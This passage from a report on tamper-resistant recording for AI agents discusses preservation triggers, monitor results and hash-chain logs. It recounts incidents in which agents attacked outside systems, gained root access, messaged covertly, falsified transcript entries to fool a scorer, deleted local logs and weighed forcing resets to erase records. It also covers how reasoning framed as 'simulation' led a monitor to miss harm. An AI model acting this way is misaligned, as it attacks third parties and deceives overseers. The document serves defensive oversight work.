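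An agent's attempt to abort its task may be a more precise signal than an error. In the January incident at Anthropic, the model tried to abort when it found its target was no longer accessible, and seven more times later in the run.

Irreversible actions are easier to define in advance. An operator can list the tools that spend money, delete records, send messages or publish files, and save every session that uses one. For the train assistant, buying a ticket would count but searching for fares would not. This rule would have saved the session in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI. It would probably also have saved the runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, since the model deleted records there.

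The list works less well when an agent has a command line, because a single tool can do almost anything. OpenAI's agents wrote messages to one another in the names of folders. They also extracted private data through a public screenshot service, by making it display the data on a web page and then reading the text from the image. A log of tool names would record only that an agent had run some commands. To recognise these actions as communication and theft, a trigger would need a classifier to analyse their content.

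### Which monitors would have caught the Anthropic incidents

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it found in July. It had built some of these monitors for customers' sessions and did not run them during cybersecurity tests.

| Monitor | Mythos 5, malicious package | Opus 4.7, attack on a real company | Internal research model, attack on outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
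| Classifiers for cyber misuse, judging the model's actions alone | More than 40% of turns | More than 40% of turns | More than 40% of turns |
| Classifier that approves or denies an agent's actions in Claude Code, a programming tool | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions | Caught, but only through the model's own remarks about harm |

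The misuse classifiers did best, but these runs are weak evidence that they can tell a dangerous test from a safe one. All of the runs began with instructions to attack something, and the classifiers reacted to those instructions within the first 7,000 tokens. They would react the same way to almost any cybersecurity test, which is why Anthropic leaves them off. An operator that wants records of such tests should keep all of them.

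The offline monitor failed on the most serious of the three incidents. The monitor consists of a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, with written instructions, followed by a second filter. The chain of thought in the Mythos 5 transcript repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, leaving only the inputs, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

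Removing the chain of thought from every transcript would make the monitor miss other incidents. In the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or their results. It caught the incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. An operator could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and save the session if either pass raised a flag. This would double the cost of monitoring but would have flagged all three incidents.

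One flagged action could trigger saving the whole session, so even the 1% might have been enough, depending on how often the monitor flags harmless actions. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, a harmless run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. At that rate, saving every session with a single flag would keep most long agent runs. For these runs, the operator may need a rule based on the share of flagged actions or on several flags close together.

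*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic has since built to run during tests. It looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. That is encouraging, but the company built them after it knew what the behaviour looked like.

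### Seven runs in 481 million

A trigger that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare enough. Anthropic's wider search in August shows how rare they can be. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. These took place in seven runs, because the attack by Opus 4.7 involved four runs against the same target.

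| Stage | Transcripts | Share containing one of the seven runs |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Flagged for review by Claude | 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Confirmed | 7 | All |

The first stage removed 98% of the transcripts, but a person picking flagged transcripts at random would still have had to read more than a million, on average, to find one of the seven runs. Even a classifier that caught all seven and wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 1,000 would raise 481,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, 20 reviewers would need about a year, or 40,000 hours of work in total, to check them.

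These figures come from Anthropic's tests and training, not from customers' sessions, where the rate could be higher or lower. Anthropic also counted only incidents at least as severe as the ones it knew about, so a search for minor harms would have found more.

False alarms do much less harm if the only consequence is that the operator keeps a file. At the average of 2 megabytes assumed earlier for an agent's transcript, all 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take up about 18 terabytes and cost around $370 a month to store. The operator should therefore require only weak suspicion to save a session, but much stronger evidence to wake an engineer or stop a customer's work. The remaining harm is to privacy, because the operator keeps somebody's private words for longer after a flag. At the rate of Anthropic's first stage, a service with a billion exchanges a day would set aside 19 million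 of them.

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI received an alert two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. On 27 June 2026, a security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

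| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes none |
| 27 June | Alert about the port sweep | Staff investigated and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Alert after the server failed under the agents' activity | Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
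| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | None at the time |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published an account of the break-in | OpenAI made contact the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual activity by the server's accounts | Staff investigated, began shutting down the tests and found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

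The alert of 27 June detected the problem but protected no one, because the people who received it had to decide whether to interrupt an expensive test, and they underestimated what they had found. A preservation trigger should not depend on such a decision. A car's recorder locks its data as soon as the airbag fires, before anyone judges how serious the crash was. The June alert could have locked the logs in the same way while the staff decided what to do.

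OpenAI preserved evidence on 5 July, but only after the agents had used the server so heavily that it failed, the closest thing to a crash in the episode. Agents that made fewer requests could have done the same damage without causing an outage.

Lost evidence does not seem to have been a major problem here, since investigators could later tell that agents had first written a file to the server on 20 April. If logs had been deleted after 30 days, those from late May would already have been gone when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, and those from 27 June would have had a week left.

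OpenAI's monitors that read the chain of thought should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

People will still dismiss some true alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had rejected correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use too long. A reviewer who dismisses a flag should therefore not be able to delete the saved session at the same time. The operator can keep the session for its full term in case the reviewer was wrong.

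### Reports from outside the service

Some harms show up only outside the service. A user who arrives at the station with an invalid ticket can report the assistant that bought it, even though every tool call succeeded. The operator can also use the report to find the right account and date. But users report only what they notice and care about. Someone who used the service to plan a fraud will not report it, and someone who followed bad medical advice may never connect it with a later illness. Saving the session as soon as the user presses a report button would at least prevent its deletion while staff work through a queue of complaints.

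A notice from a victim is often harder to match to a session, because the victim may have only a network address, a time and some stolen credentials. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the connection after it found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, and had also found that account and the address of OpenAI's server. OpenAI could not have told which runs to save until the two companies compared this evidence. A credible notice should therefore stop deletion for every session that could be involved.

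A legal hold is an instruction to stop routine deletion because of a lawsuit or an official investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported in August that several state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, and that Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena. By then the break-in was weeks old and publicly known. A hold is harder for an operator to ignore than a user's complaint because it has the force of law, but it cannot recover anything the operator has already deleted.

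Two US state laws define incidents that the largest AI developers must report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm;
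- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

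These definitions are too narrow to be the main trigger for preservation. On a plain reading, none of Anthropic's four incidents would qualify under the California law, since Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries and found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. The deadlines also start only when the developer knows about the incident, so they don't shorten the discovery delay. But the deadlines do give an operator a strong practical reason to save records early, because a company with 72 hours to describe an incident has little time to work out which logs it still has.

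### Harm that no single session shows

All of these triggers start from an event, but some harms are changes in how often something happens, and each session looks unremarkable on its own. After an update, a model might become slightly more likely to agree with false beliefs, or slightly worse at advising people who write in a particular dialect. No classifier threshold would separate the sessions after the update from those before it.

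OpenAI found changes of this kind when it reviewed millions of past runs. During the training that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in, agents increasingly probed their surroundings beyond the limits of their task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, so it would not have revealed the sharp rise in more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share.

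The recorder should save a random sample of sessions, whether or not anything seems wrong with them. If it saves only flagged sessions and the number of flags doubles, investigators can't tell from that archive alone whether the model became worse or the classifier became more sensitive. A random sample also gives them examples of normal behaviour for comparison.

If a service with a billion exchanges a day saves one in every 1,000, it keeps a million exchanges, or 4 gigabytes of text, per day. Storing a year's worth would cost about $29 a month at the price assumed earlier. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. If a behaviour were that common among customers, the daily sample would contain about 250 examples, give or take 30, so a rise to 500 would stand out within a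 day.

The same sample would be almost useless for finding a single rare incident. An event that occurs once in 69 million exchanges would happen about 14 times a day on this service but appear in the sample only about once every ten weeks. Similarly, before July, Anthropic ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts for most of its tests, and it did not find the incidents until it searched much more widely.

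The sample has to include the full text because nobody knows in advance which problems will need counting. Anthropic had not been closely tracking its models' biased reading of evidence until it investigated the incidents. It could then measure how often this had happened in earlier training because it still had the transcripts. Daily counts of known problems alone would not have made this possible.

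An even sample also contains few examples of uncommon uses. If one exchange in 100,000 is a request for help in a medical emergency, a million sampled exchanges will include about ten, too few to reveal a moderate decline in the quality of the advice. The operator can sample such exchanges more heavily and then correct for this when it calculates overall rates. Anthropic did something similar with its training episodes, sampling from particular families of tasks and weighting the results by the size of each family. But the operator has to know which uses to sample more heavily, and a decline that affects a group nobody singled out may take months to show up.

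## Can the recorder be kept out of reach of the AI system it records?

A saved session helps investigators only if the agent in it could not change the record. A crash can destroy an aircraft's recorder, but nothing on board tries to edit the recording, whereas some AI agents do try to edit theirs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

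### What separate hardware does for an aircraft

An AI service has little need for a flight recorder's armour, because a provider can copy each log entry to several data centres within seconds. The dangers to an AI log come from software. Anyone with the right permissions can delete the log. A reset, which returns a machine or session to an earlier saved state, can wipe the latest entries. An agent that gains control of the machine that writes the log can stop the logging or change what the machine writes.

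Repairs can destroy evidence too. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI replaced the internal server that its agents had been using as a message board, which erased the messages, though it had saved the old server's storage the day before. Two weeks after the replacement, it wiped and reinstalled the machines that agents had taken over. Wiping machines is normal after a break-in, but it would have erased any log kept only on them.

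The cockpit voice recorder's reserve power is a more useful model. The equivalent for an AI service is a recorder that runs on a different machine and under a different account from the agent, and receives each entry as it happens. If the agent's machine crashes, the recorder already has everything up to that moment. It should also keep running after the session ends, because programs an agent starts can outlast the agent. In July, a program started by one agent posted a message about three and a half hours after the last entry in that agent's transcript. Wijk and colleagues think the transcript is probably missing its end, but a program can also keep running without the agent.

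A recorder on separate hardware still depends on its sources. A flight data recorder takes its measurements from the aircraft's sensors and stores wrong readings along with right ones. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air failed just after take-off. It showed about 75 degrees while the other showed about 15. The recorder stored both readings, and investigators could see the fault because the two disagreed. An AI log also needs a second source, so that investigators can find faults by comparing the two.

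### Where the recorder can sit

The easiest place to record is the agent's workspace, meaning the files and programs it works with. It is usually in a container, a walled-off environment on a shared computer. A log there can include every command and file change, but the agent may be able to open the log like any other file.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-source agents that people run on their own computers. It found that most such agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. On three of the four, an attacker who could only send the agent messages tampered with the log in at least one of three attempts. This attack succeeded on NemoClaw even though it runs the whole agent in a locked-down container, which blocked several other attacks.

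Pirch and colleagues recommend letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and making the log append-only, so that it accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. This would stop ordinary tampering, but an agent that gained root access (full administrative control of the machine) could switch the protection off.

To judge whether an attack had worked, Pirch and colleagues used a monitor beneath the agents' workspace rather than the agents' own logs. They attached it to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file and network operation. The monitor caught a forbidden change even if the agent undid it a moment later. At first it followed only a single program, so it could miss other programs that the agent launched and containers that a separate service started on the agent's behalf. The researchers had to extend it to cover both.

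An agent may also reach this level. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two of its agents independently gained root access to the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contained their test environment. On 19 July agents gained root access to a machine hosting another container and moved into connected systems. A monitor on such a machine is useful only if it sends its entries elsewhere before the agent takes control. OpenAI has since been adding sensors to these machines to detect agents that gain extra privileges, and standard account and network monitoring across its research systems.

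The recorder can sit at a tool gateway, a server that every tool call has to pass through and that is separate from the gateway that receives users' requests. The tool gateway can log a call before carrying it out, and the agent keeps no files there. For the train assistant, it would log each fare search and each calendar entry. It records much less when an agent has a command line, because the agent can write a script that takes hundreds of actions and run it with one call, and the gateway logs only that call.

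A gateway is also exposed to attack, because the agent has to send it requests. In OpenAI's test environment, agents were supposed to get software packages only through a similar system, the internal server that they turned into a message board. They found flaws in it that let them reach the internet, and they gained administrator rights over it in June and again in July. A gateway should therefore send its entries straight to a store where it can add records but not delete them.

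A recorder at the model server can capture everything the model reads and writes, including the chain of thought. An agent can't avoid the server, because the model has to produce more text there before the agent can decide on its next step. But the server handles only text. It can record the call the model requested and the result that came back, but not whether the result is true or what a program does once the agent has started it.

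The record can be kept on the system the AI acts upon. If the assistant buys a train ticket, the railway's log shows the purchase, whatever the transcript contains. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the July break-in through this kind of record, in security data that it sorts with the help of a language model. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

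A victim's log shows an intruder's actions without the instructions or reasoning behind them. It also belongs to another organisation, which decides how much to record and how long to keep it. The intruder may be able to alter the log, and OpenAI's agents gained root access to at least one of Hugging Face's production machines.

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses | Who could alter it |
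|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's workspace | Commands, files, program output | Whatever the agent deletes or a reset wipes | The agent, or anyone who can instruct it |
| Machine beneath the workspace | File and network operations, new programs | Reasoning; programs the monitor doesn't follow | The operator, or an agent with root access |
| Tool gateway | Each call and its response | Steps inside a script; actions that take another route | The operator, or an agent that breaks into the gateway |
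| Model server | Inputs, chain of thought, requested calls, returned results | What actually ran; programs running in the background | The operator, or an agent that breaks into the server |
| System acted upon | The effects of the agent's actions | Instructions and reasoning | Its owner, or an agent that breaks in |

The model server is the best single place for a recorder in an AI service, since it is hard to bypass and the agent has no ordinary access to it. If the agent can run code, the operator also needs a recorder that captures what the agent does, either at the tool gateway or on the host machine. The two recorders should not share administrator accounts, because an agent that stole one password could then alter both.

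### The falsified transcripts of July 2026

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, the independent evaluator, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. One of their two main sources was the 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The other was a copy of the message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

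The agents were taking the ExploitGym test, in which each attack has to use one particular flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim was always to fool the scorer, not people.

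The 96 transcripts make up about 7% of the total. The falsified entries the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to recognise. In one, the transcript shows a command followed by a result the command could not have produced.

Wijk and colleagues expect the true share of falsified entries to be higher than the share they found, because their automated search overlooked some that they knew about from other evidence, including one by the agent that founded the message board. They also can't rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to find. They argue that agents could hardly have gone from crude experiments to undetectable ones without leaving some cases in between, and they found none. The argument is plausible, but it relies on the same kind of search that had already missed cases. An earlier search for deception had found no falsified tool calls, and the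 investigators learned of them only on their third visit, a month after the attack.

The chain of thought helped to expose the false entries. Each falsification required preparatory steps that appear in the transcript, and the agents did not try to disguise their reasoning. After a successful experiment, some wrote in their chain of thought that it had worked. An agent whose reasoning also hid its intentions would have been much harder to catch.

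Separation did protect the transcripts from later editing. Many agents found logs of their own actions inside their containers and often edited or deleted them. This did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism. The agents usually realised that the local files were not the authoritative copy, but some deleted entries anyway in case it helped. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had changed an earlier entry in the authoritative transcript by 13 July, when their study period ended. Agents went much further into OpenAI's systems over the next six days, so the finding may not hold for those days.

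The transcripts had gaps as well as false entries. Containers sometimes reset, which returned the agent and its transcript to an earlier state. By one estimate, resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they joined the message board. The messages they had posted there survived, and one agent found messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

Some agents considered deliberately causing a reset to clean up their records. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any succeeded, but a successful attempt could have erased the evidence. They are fairly confident that none did, because the agents discussed the problem at length on the message board and kept failing. A recorder that only adds entries would remove the doubt, because when a session went back to an earlier state, it would keep the abandoned stretch and add a note that a reset had occurred.

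The investigators also had a problem that better recording would not solve. They could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. The analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues did not catch them lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed a lie. An operator that keeps the record out of an agent's reach should also avoid relying on a copy of that agent's model to interpret it.

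### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the recorder wrote them, and completeness if every relevant event reached the recorder. Most security techniques for logs protect integrity, so they can give a false sense of safety when events are missing.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that links its entries with cryptographic fingerprints to reveal later changes. In tests on altered simulated logs of 10,000 entries, the full design detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. But the paper states that the design does not aim to guarantee that every action is recorded. An action that bypasses the gateway where the recorder sits leaves no entry. The paper suggests that a hardware check on the gateway's software could make bypassing it harder, but the researchers have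 not built one.

Their recorder also can't guarantee that anything written after an attacker takes over the machine is true. It can show that older entries have not changed, and a copy on another machine can preserve them. If such a recorder had taken its tool results from the agents' workspaces in July, it would have preserved the false entries unchanged, because they were already false when it received them. It also omits the chain of thought by design, so it would have missed some of the clearest evidence against the agents.

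Measuring a log's completeness requires evidence from outside the log. Wijk and colleagues compared the transcripts with the message board. For each message an agent posted, some transcript should contain the action that posted it. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for those actions.

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
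| Found the probable agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators concluded that they had transcripts for the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that those transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of the activity. Some of the missing actions were lost in resets, and others happened after a transcript was cut off.

This method had already exposed a much larger gap. For most of the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they traced messages from the board, they found that most of the authors were missing from this set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. Even if all 285 transcripts were unaltered, the investigators would still have missed most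 of the attack. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

The check cannot find an agent that acted alone and never posted, and some agents exchanged files through outside services instead of the board. Agents could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator rights over its server by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely to have mattered, because every attempt they saw to edit or delete a message had failed and the agents had little reason to try.

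An operator can run the same kind of comparison all the time. Suppose the model server recorded 12 tool calls from the train assistant, but the network's log shows 13 requests to the railway. One request did not come from a recorded call, and somebody should find out how it was made. The comparison is harder when agents run scripts, because one call can legitimately produce hundreds of requests. The operator can still check that each connection began while a recorded call was running, and investigate any that did not.

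The comparison works only if the two logs have different sources. If the gateway and the network monitor both copy their entries from a file in the agent's workspace, any false entry in that file will appear in both logs, and comparing them won't reveal it.

### When the recorder fails and nobody notices

A recorder can also stop because of an ordinary mistake. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large piece of software into smaller services and left out a setting that one of them needed to send entries to the audit log. From then on, that service silently dropped its entries. Business customers use this log to see administrative changes to their accounts, such as a new access key or a removed user, and it does not contain conversations.

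An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the problem, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of entries. The company learned of the problem from customers on 19 February 2026. Engineers corrected the setting in a little over two hours, but by then the gap had lasted 81 to 110 days, depending on when in November it began.

The outage affected 18 types of entry, and OpenAI could only partly reconstruct them from other databases. It lost the record of who had made each change and from which network address. For some types, it could recover only the latest change to each item. If an intruder had created an access key in December and deleted it in January, the restored log might show both events but not who was responsible, which is usually the first thing an investigator wants to know.

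OpenAI has since added an alarm for unexpected falls in the number of log entries of each type. Counting by type makes a failure in one service easier to detect. If the faulty service had produced 2% of all entries, the total would have fallen by only 2%, less than it might on an ordinary quiet day, but the counts for that service's own types would have dropped sharply. OpenAI is also keeping a record in a second place of who makes each change, so it can recover this information if the log fails again.

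Counts don't help if an agent suppresses a dozen entries out of millions. To catch such small omissions, the model server can number each tool call before the call goes anywhere else. If the recorder receives calls 41 and 43 from a session but not 42, it can raise an alarm at once. The numbers have to come from outside the recorder, because numbers assigned on receipt would never show a gap.

Another common safeguard is a heartbeat, a short message that a system sends at regular intervals so that a missing message reveals a failure. Some of the agents in July invented their own version to learn when their containers would reset. They set up programs that posted to the message board at regular intervals, and the last post before a gap marked the time of the reset.

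A test of the whole path from the service to the central log store would have revealed OpenAI's outage. A heartbeat from the store would not have, because the store was working and one service had stopped sending to it. To test the path, the operator could create a dummy access key every hour and check that the entry appears in the log. OpenAI would then have found the fault in about an hour instead of about three months. US installation rules require a simple form of this test on aircraft, a sound or visual signal that lets the crew check before a flight that each recorder is working.

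### Should the service stop when recording stops?

An aircraft may keep flying for a limited time after a recorder breaks. Under US rules, if a recorder fails after take-off, the airline may finish the flight as planned and may fly the aircraft to a place that can repair it. The FAA also publishes lists of equipment that may be out of order at departure. These lists typically give an airline three days of flying to repair one recorder, if the other one works.

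This tolerance makes sense for aircraft because the recorder plays no part in flying, so its loss matters only if the flight ends in an accident. An AI service differs in at least two ways. The monitors that look for dangerous behaviour often read the same data as the recorder, so a single fault can disable both. The agent may also have caused the fault. If a recorder fails while an agent is probing the machines around it, the operator should treat the failure as a possible attack.

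The harm done by stopping also varies a great deal. A test such as ExploitGym serves no customers and deliberately runs with some safeguards switched off, so it should stop as soon as its recorder does. OpenAI is already developing tools to halt a whole category of tests at once and to end a test if staff do not answer an alert. The loss of a recorder could trigger the same tools. Most ordinary chats can continue during a short recorder outage, because cutting off millions of people would do more harm than losing an hour of routine chat logs.

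Agents that act for customers are the difficult case, because stopping halfway through a task can itself do damage. An agent stopped while moving records from one database to another might leave half of them in each. The operator can avoid some of this damage by requiring the recorder to confirm each entry before the tool call runs. If no confirmation arrives, the agent waits, and no unlogged action has been taken. The delay would be small compared with the several seconds a model may need to write the call. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built typically added about 48 microseconds per entry on a single computer, and confirmation from another data centre would take milliseconds.

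During a longer outage, the operator could keep running for a limited time with a second recorder, as aviation does. If the tool gateway's log fails but the model server's still works, sessions already under way could finish, while new sessions with access to money or a command line would have to wait. If both fail, the agents should stop as soon as they safely can. The time limit should be hours instead of days, because one faulty recorder at an AI service can leave thousands of sessions unrecorded at once.

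An automatic stop also creates a risk, because anyone who can break the recorder can shut down the service. An attacker might flood the recorder with entries until it falls behind. An agent might do the same by accident, as OpenAI's agents did when their messages overloaded the internal server in early July. The operator can limit how many entries each session may send and pause only the sessions that exceed the limit, so that one runaway agent loses access to tools while the others keep theirs.

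## Can the record be trusted if the company under investigation keeps it?

Even when an agent can't reach the recorder, the people who administer it work for the operator. After an incident the operator may face lawsuits, fines and lost customers, so it has a stake in what the record shows. It can alter entries, or withhold them by deleting them or handing over only some. It can also set the terms on which outsiders read the record, such as which questions they may ask, how long they may stay and what they may publish.

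Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts OpenAI gave them in the summer of 2026, but the attestation that they were unredacted came from OpenAI, the company under investigation. Cryptography could have let the investigators check for later changes with little effort. It helps much less if a company withholds transcripts, and it doesn't change the terms of access.

### Three entries in a hash chain

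A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length number called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

A toy version with two-digit hashes shows how this works. Multiply the number in the entry by 7, add 3 times the previous hash, and keep the last two digits. Suppose the train assistant makes three entries:

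| Entry | Number recorded | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for trains | 12 fares found | 7 × 12 + 3 × 0 = 84 | 84 |
| 2. Buy a ticket | £45 | 7 × 45 + 3 × 84 = 567 | 67 |
| 3. Write to the calendar | 1 event | 7 × 1 + 3 × 67 = 208 | 08 |

The user complains that the ticket was not cheap, and somebody at the provider changes £45 to £25. Entry 2 now gives 7 × 25 + 3 × 84 = 427, so its hash should be 27, but the log still has 67. If that person changes the hash to 27, the link to entry 3 breaks, because 7 × 1 + 3 × 27 = 88 and the log has 08 as entry 3's hash. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log.

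The operator can easily do this, because it runs the recorder. The rewritten chain is consistent and ends in 88 instead of 08. Only someone who had kept the old final hash could detect the change. A hash chain therefore gives no protection against the operator until someone outside the operator's control has a copy of one of its hashes.

The toy function is also easy to cheat, since a price of £145 gives the same hash as £45. Real recorders use functions such as SHA-256, whose 32-byte hashes have about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

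### Merkle trees and published roots

A Merkle tree condenses a batch of entries into a single hash, called the root. The recorder combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. If a batch has three entries, the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues counts the last one twice to make four.

The toy version combines two hashes by adding 7 times the left one to 3 times the right one and again keeping the last two digits. The first pair, 84 and 67, gives 89. The second pair, 08 and 08, gives 80. Combining 89 and 80 gives the root, 63. If somebody changes the ticket price to £25 and recalculates everything, the root becomes 23.

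The tree also lets an investigator check one entry without seeing the others. To prove that the £45 purchase belongs to the batch, the operator supplies the entry and two hashes, 84 and 80. The investigator calculates 67 from the entry, then 89, then 63, and compares 63 with the root. The number of hashes grows slowly with the size of the batch. In a batch of a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

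The operator then anchors the root, which means publishing it somewhere the operator can't change it later. If the operator alters an entry after that, the log will no longer match the published root. The operator can still rewrite entries it hasn't yet anchored, but a company that wants to change the record will usually decide to do so only after it learns of the harm. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Publishing even one root a day would have anchored the record of the attack by then.

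Anchoring can also make withholding easier to notice. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain consists of small records, each with a sequence number, a time, the tool's name and a hash of the contents. The contents are stored separately, so an operator could give investigators the whole list of records and let them choose which contents to request. The operator could still refuse to hand over the contents of entry 412, or say it had lost them, but it could not claim that the entry had never existed.

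### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype of this design, the Agent Flight Recorder, in about 1,500 lines of Python. It intercepts each tool call and adds an entry to a hash chain. It then gathers every 100 entries into a Merkle tree and prepares the tree's root for a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Each root also incorporates the previous one, so removing a whole batch leaves a visible gap.

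For most of the tests, the researchers simulated an agent that made up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds, such as database queries and file changes. They added the design's layers one at a time and tried four kinds of tampering at ten positions in the log. The fourth kind was a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people.

| Layers in use | Typical time per entry | Bytes per entry | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
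|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 microseconds | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured entries | 6.0 microseconds | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Plus Merkle tree | 48.8 microseconds | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Plus anchoring | 47.6 microseconds | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain detected edits and deletions everywhere except at the last entry, because no later entry depends on it. The Merkle tree detected them there too. Only anchoring exposed a fork, because both versions of a forked log are internally consistent and a reader needs an outside reference to know which came first.

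These percentages are weak evidence of how the recorder would do against a clever opponent. They come from a single set of runs, and they follow largely from the mathematics once the researchers assume that the verifier holds the right hashes. The time and storage figures are more informative. The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one entry in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch and the recorder had to prepare and sign the root. A working system could do that in the background. The researchers also replayed 38 actions from real coding agents and found a similar pattern.

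Anchoring 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices for a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. On Ethereum itself, the same anchors would cost $6,885. Anchoring entries in smaller batches leaves less of the log exposed to rewriting but costs more. At one entry per second, batches of ten would expose ten seconds of the log at a time and cost about $23, while batches of 1,000 would expose 17 minutes and cost 23 cents.

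A large AI service could pay much less than these figures, because a root is the same size however many entries it covers. If the service combined all its sessions into one tree every ten seconds, it would publish 8,640 roots a day, which would cost about $20 at the assumed price.

The paper lists four limits besides missing events and false entries written after a break-in. One of them, the loss of the log's contents, matters particularly when the operator is the suspect. The blockchain holds only the root, so if the operator loses or destroys the contents and nobody else has a copy, the root can be used to prove that the log existed but not to recover it. An operator can also delay publishing the root while it decides what the log should contain, so somebody outside has to watch for late roots and ask about them.

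### Choosing where to publish

The root can go to several places, and each requires the reader to trust somebody different. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare four.

| Method | How it works | Whom the reader has to trust |
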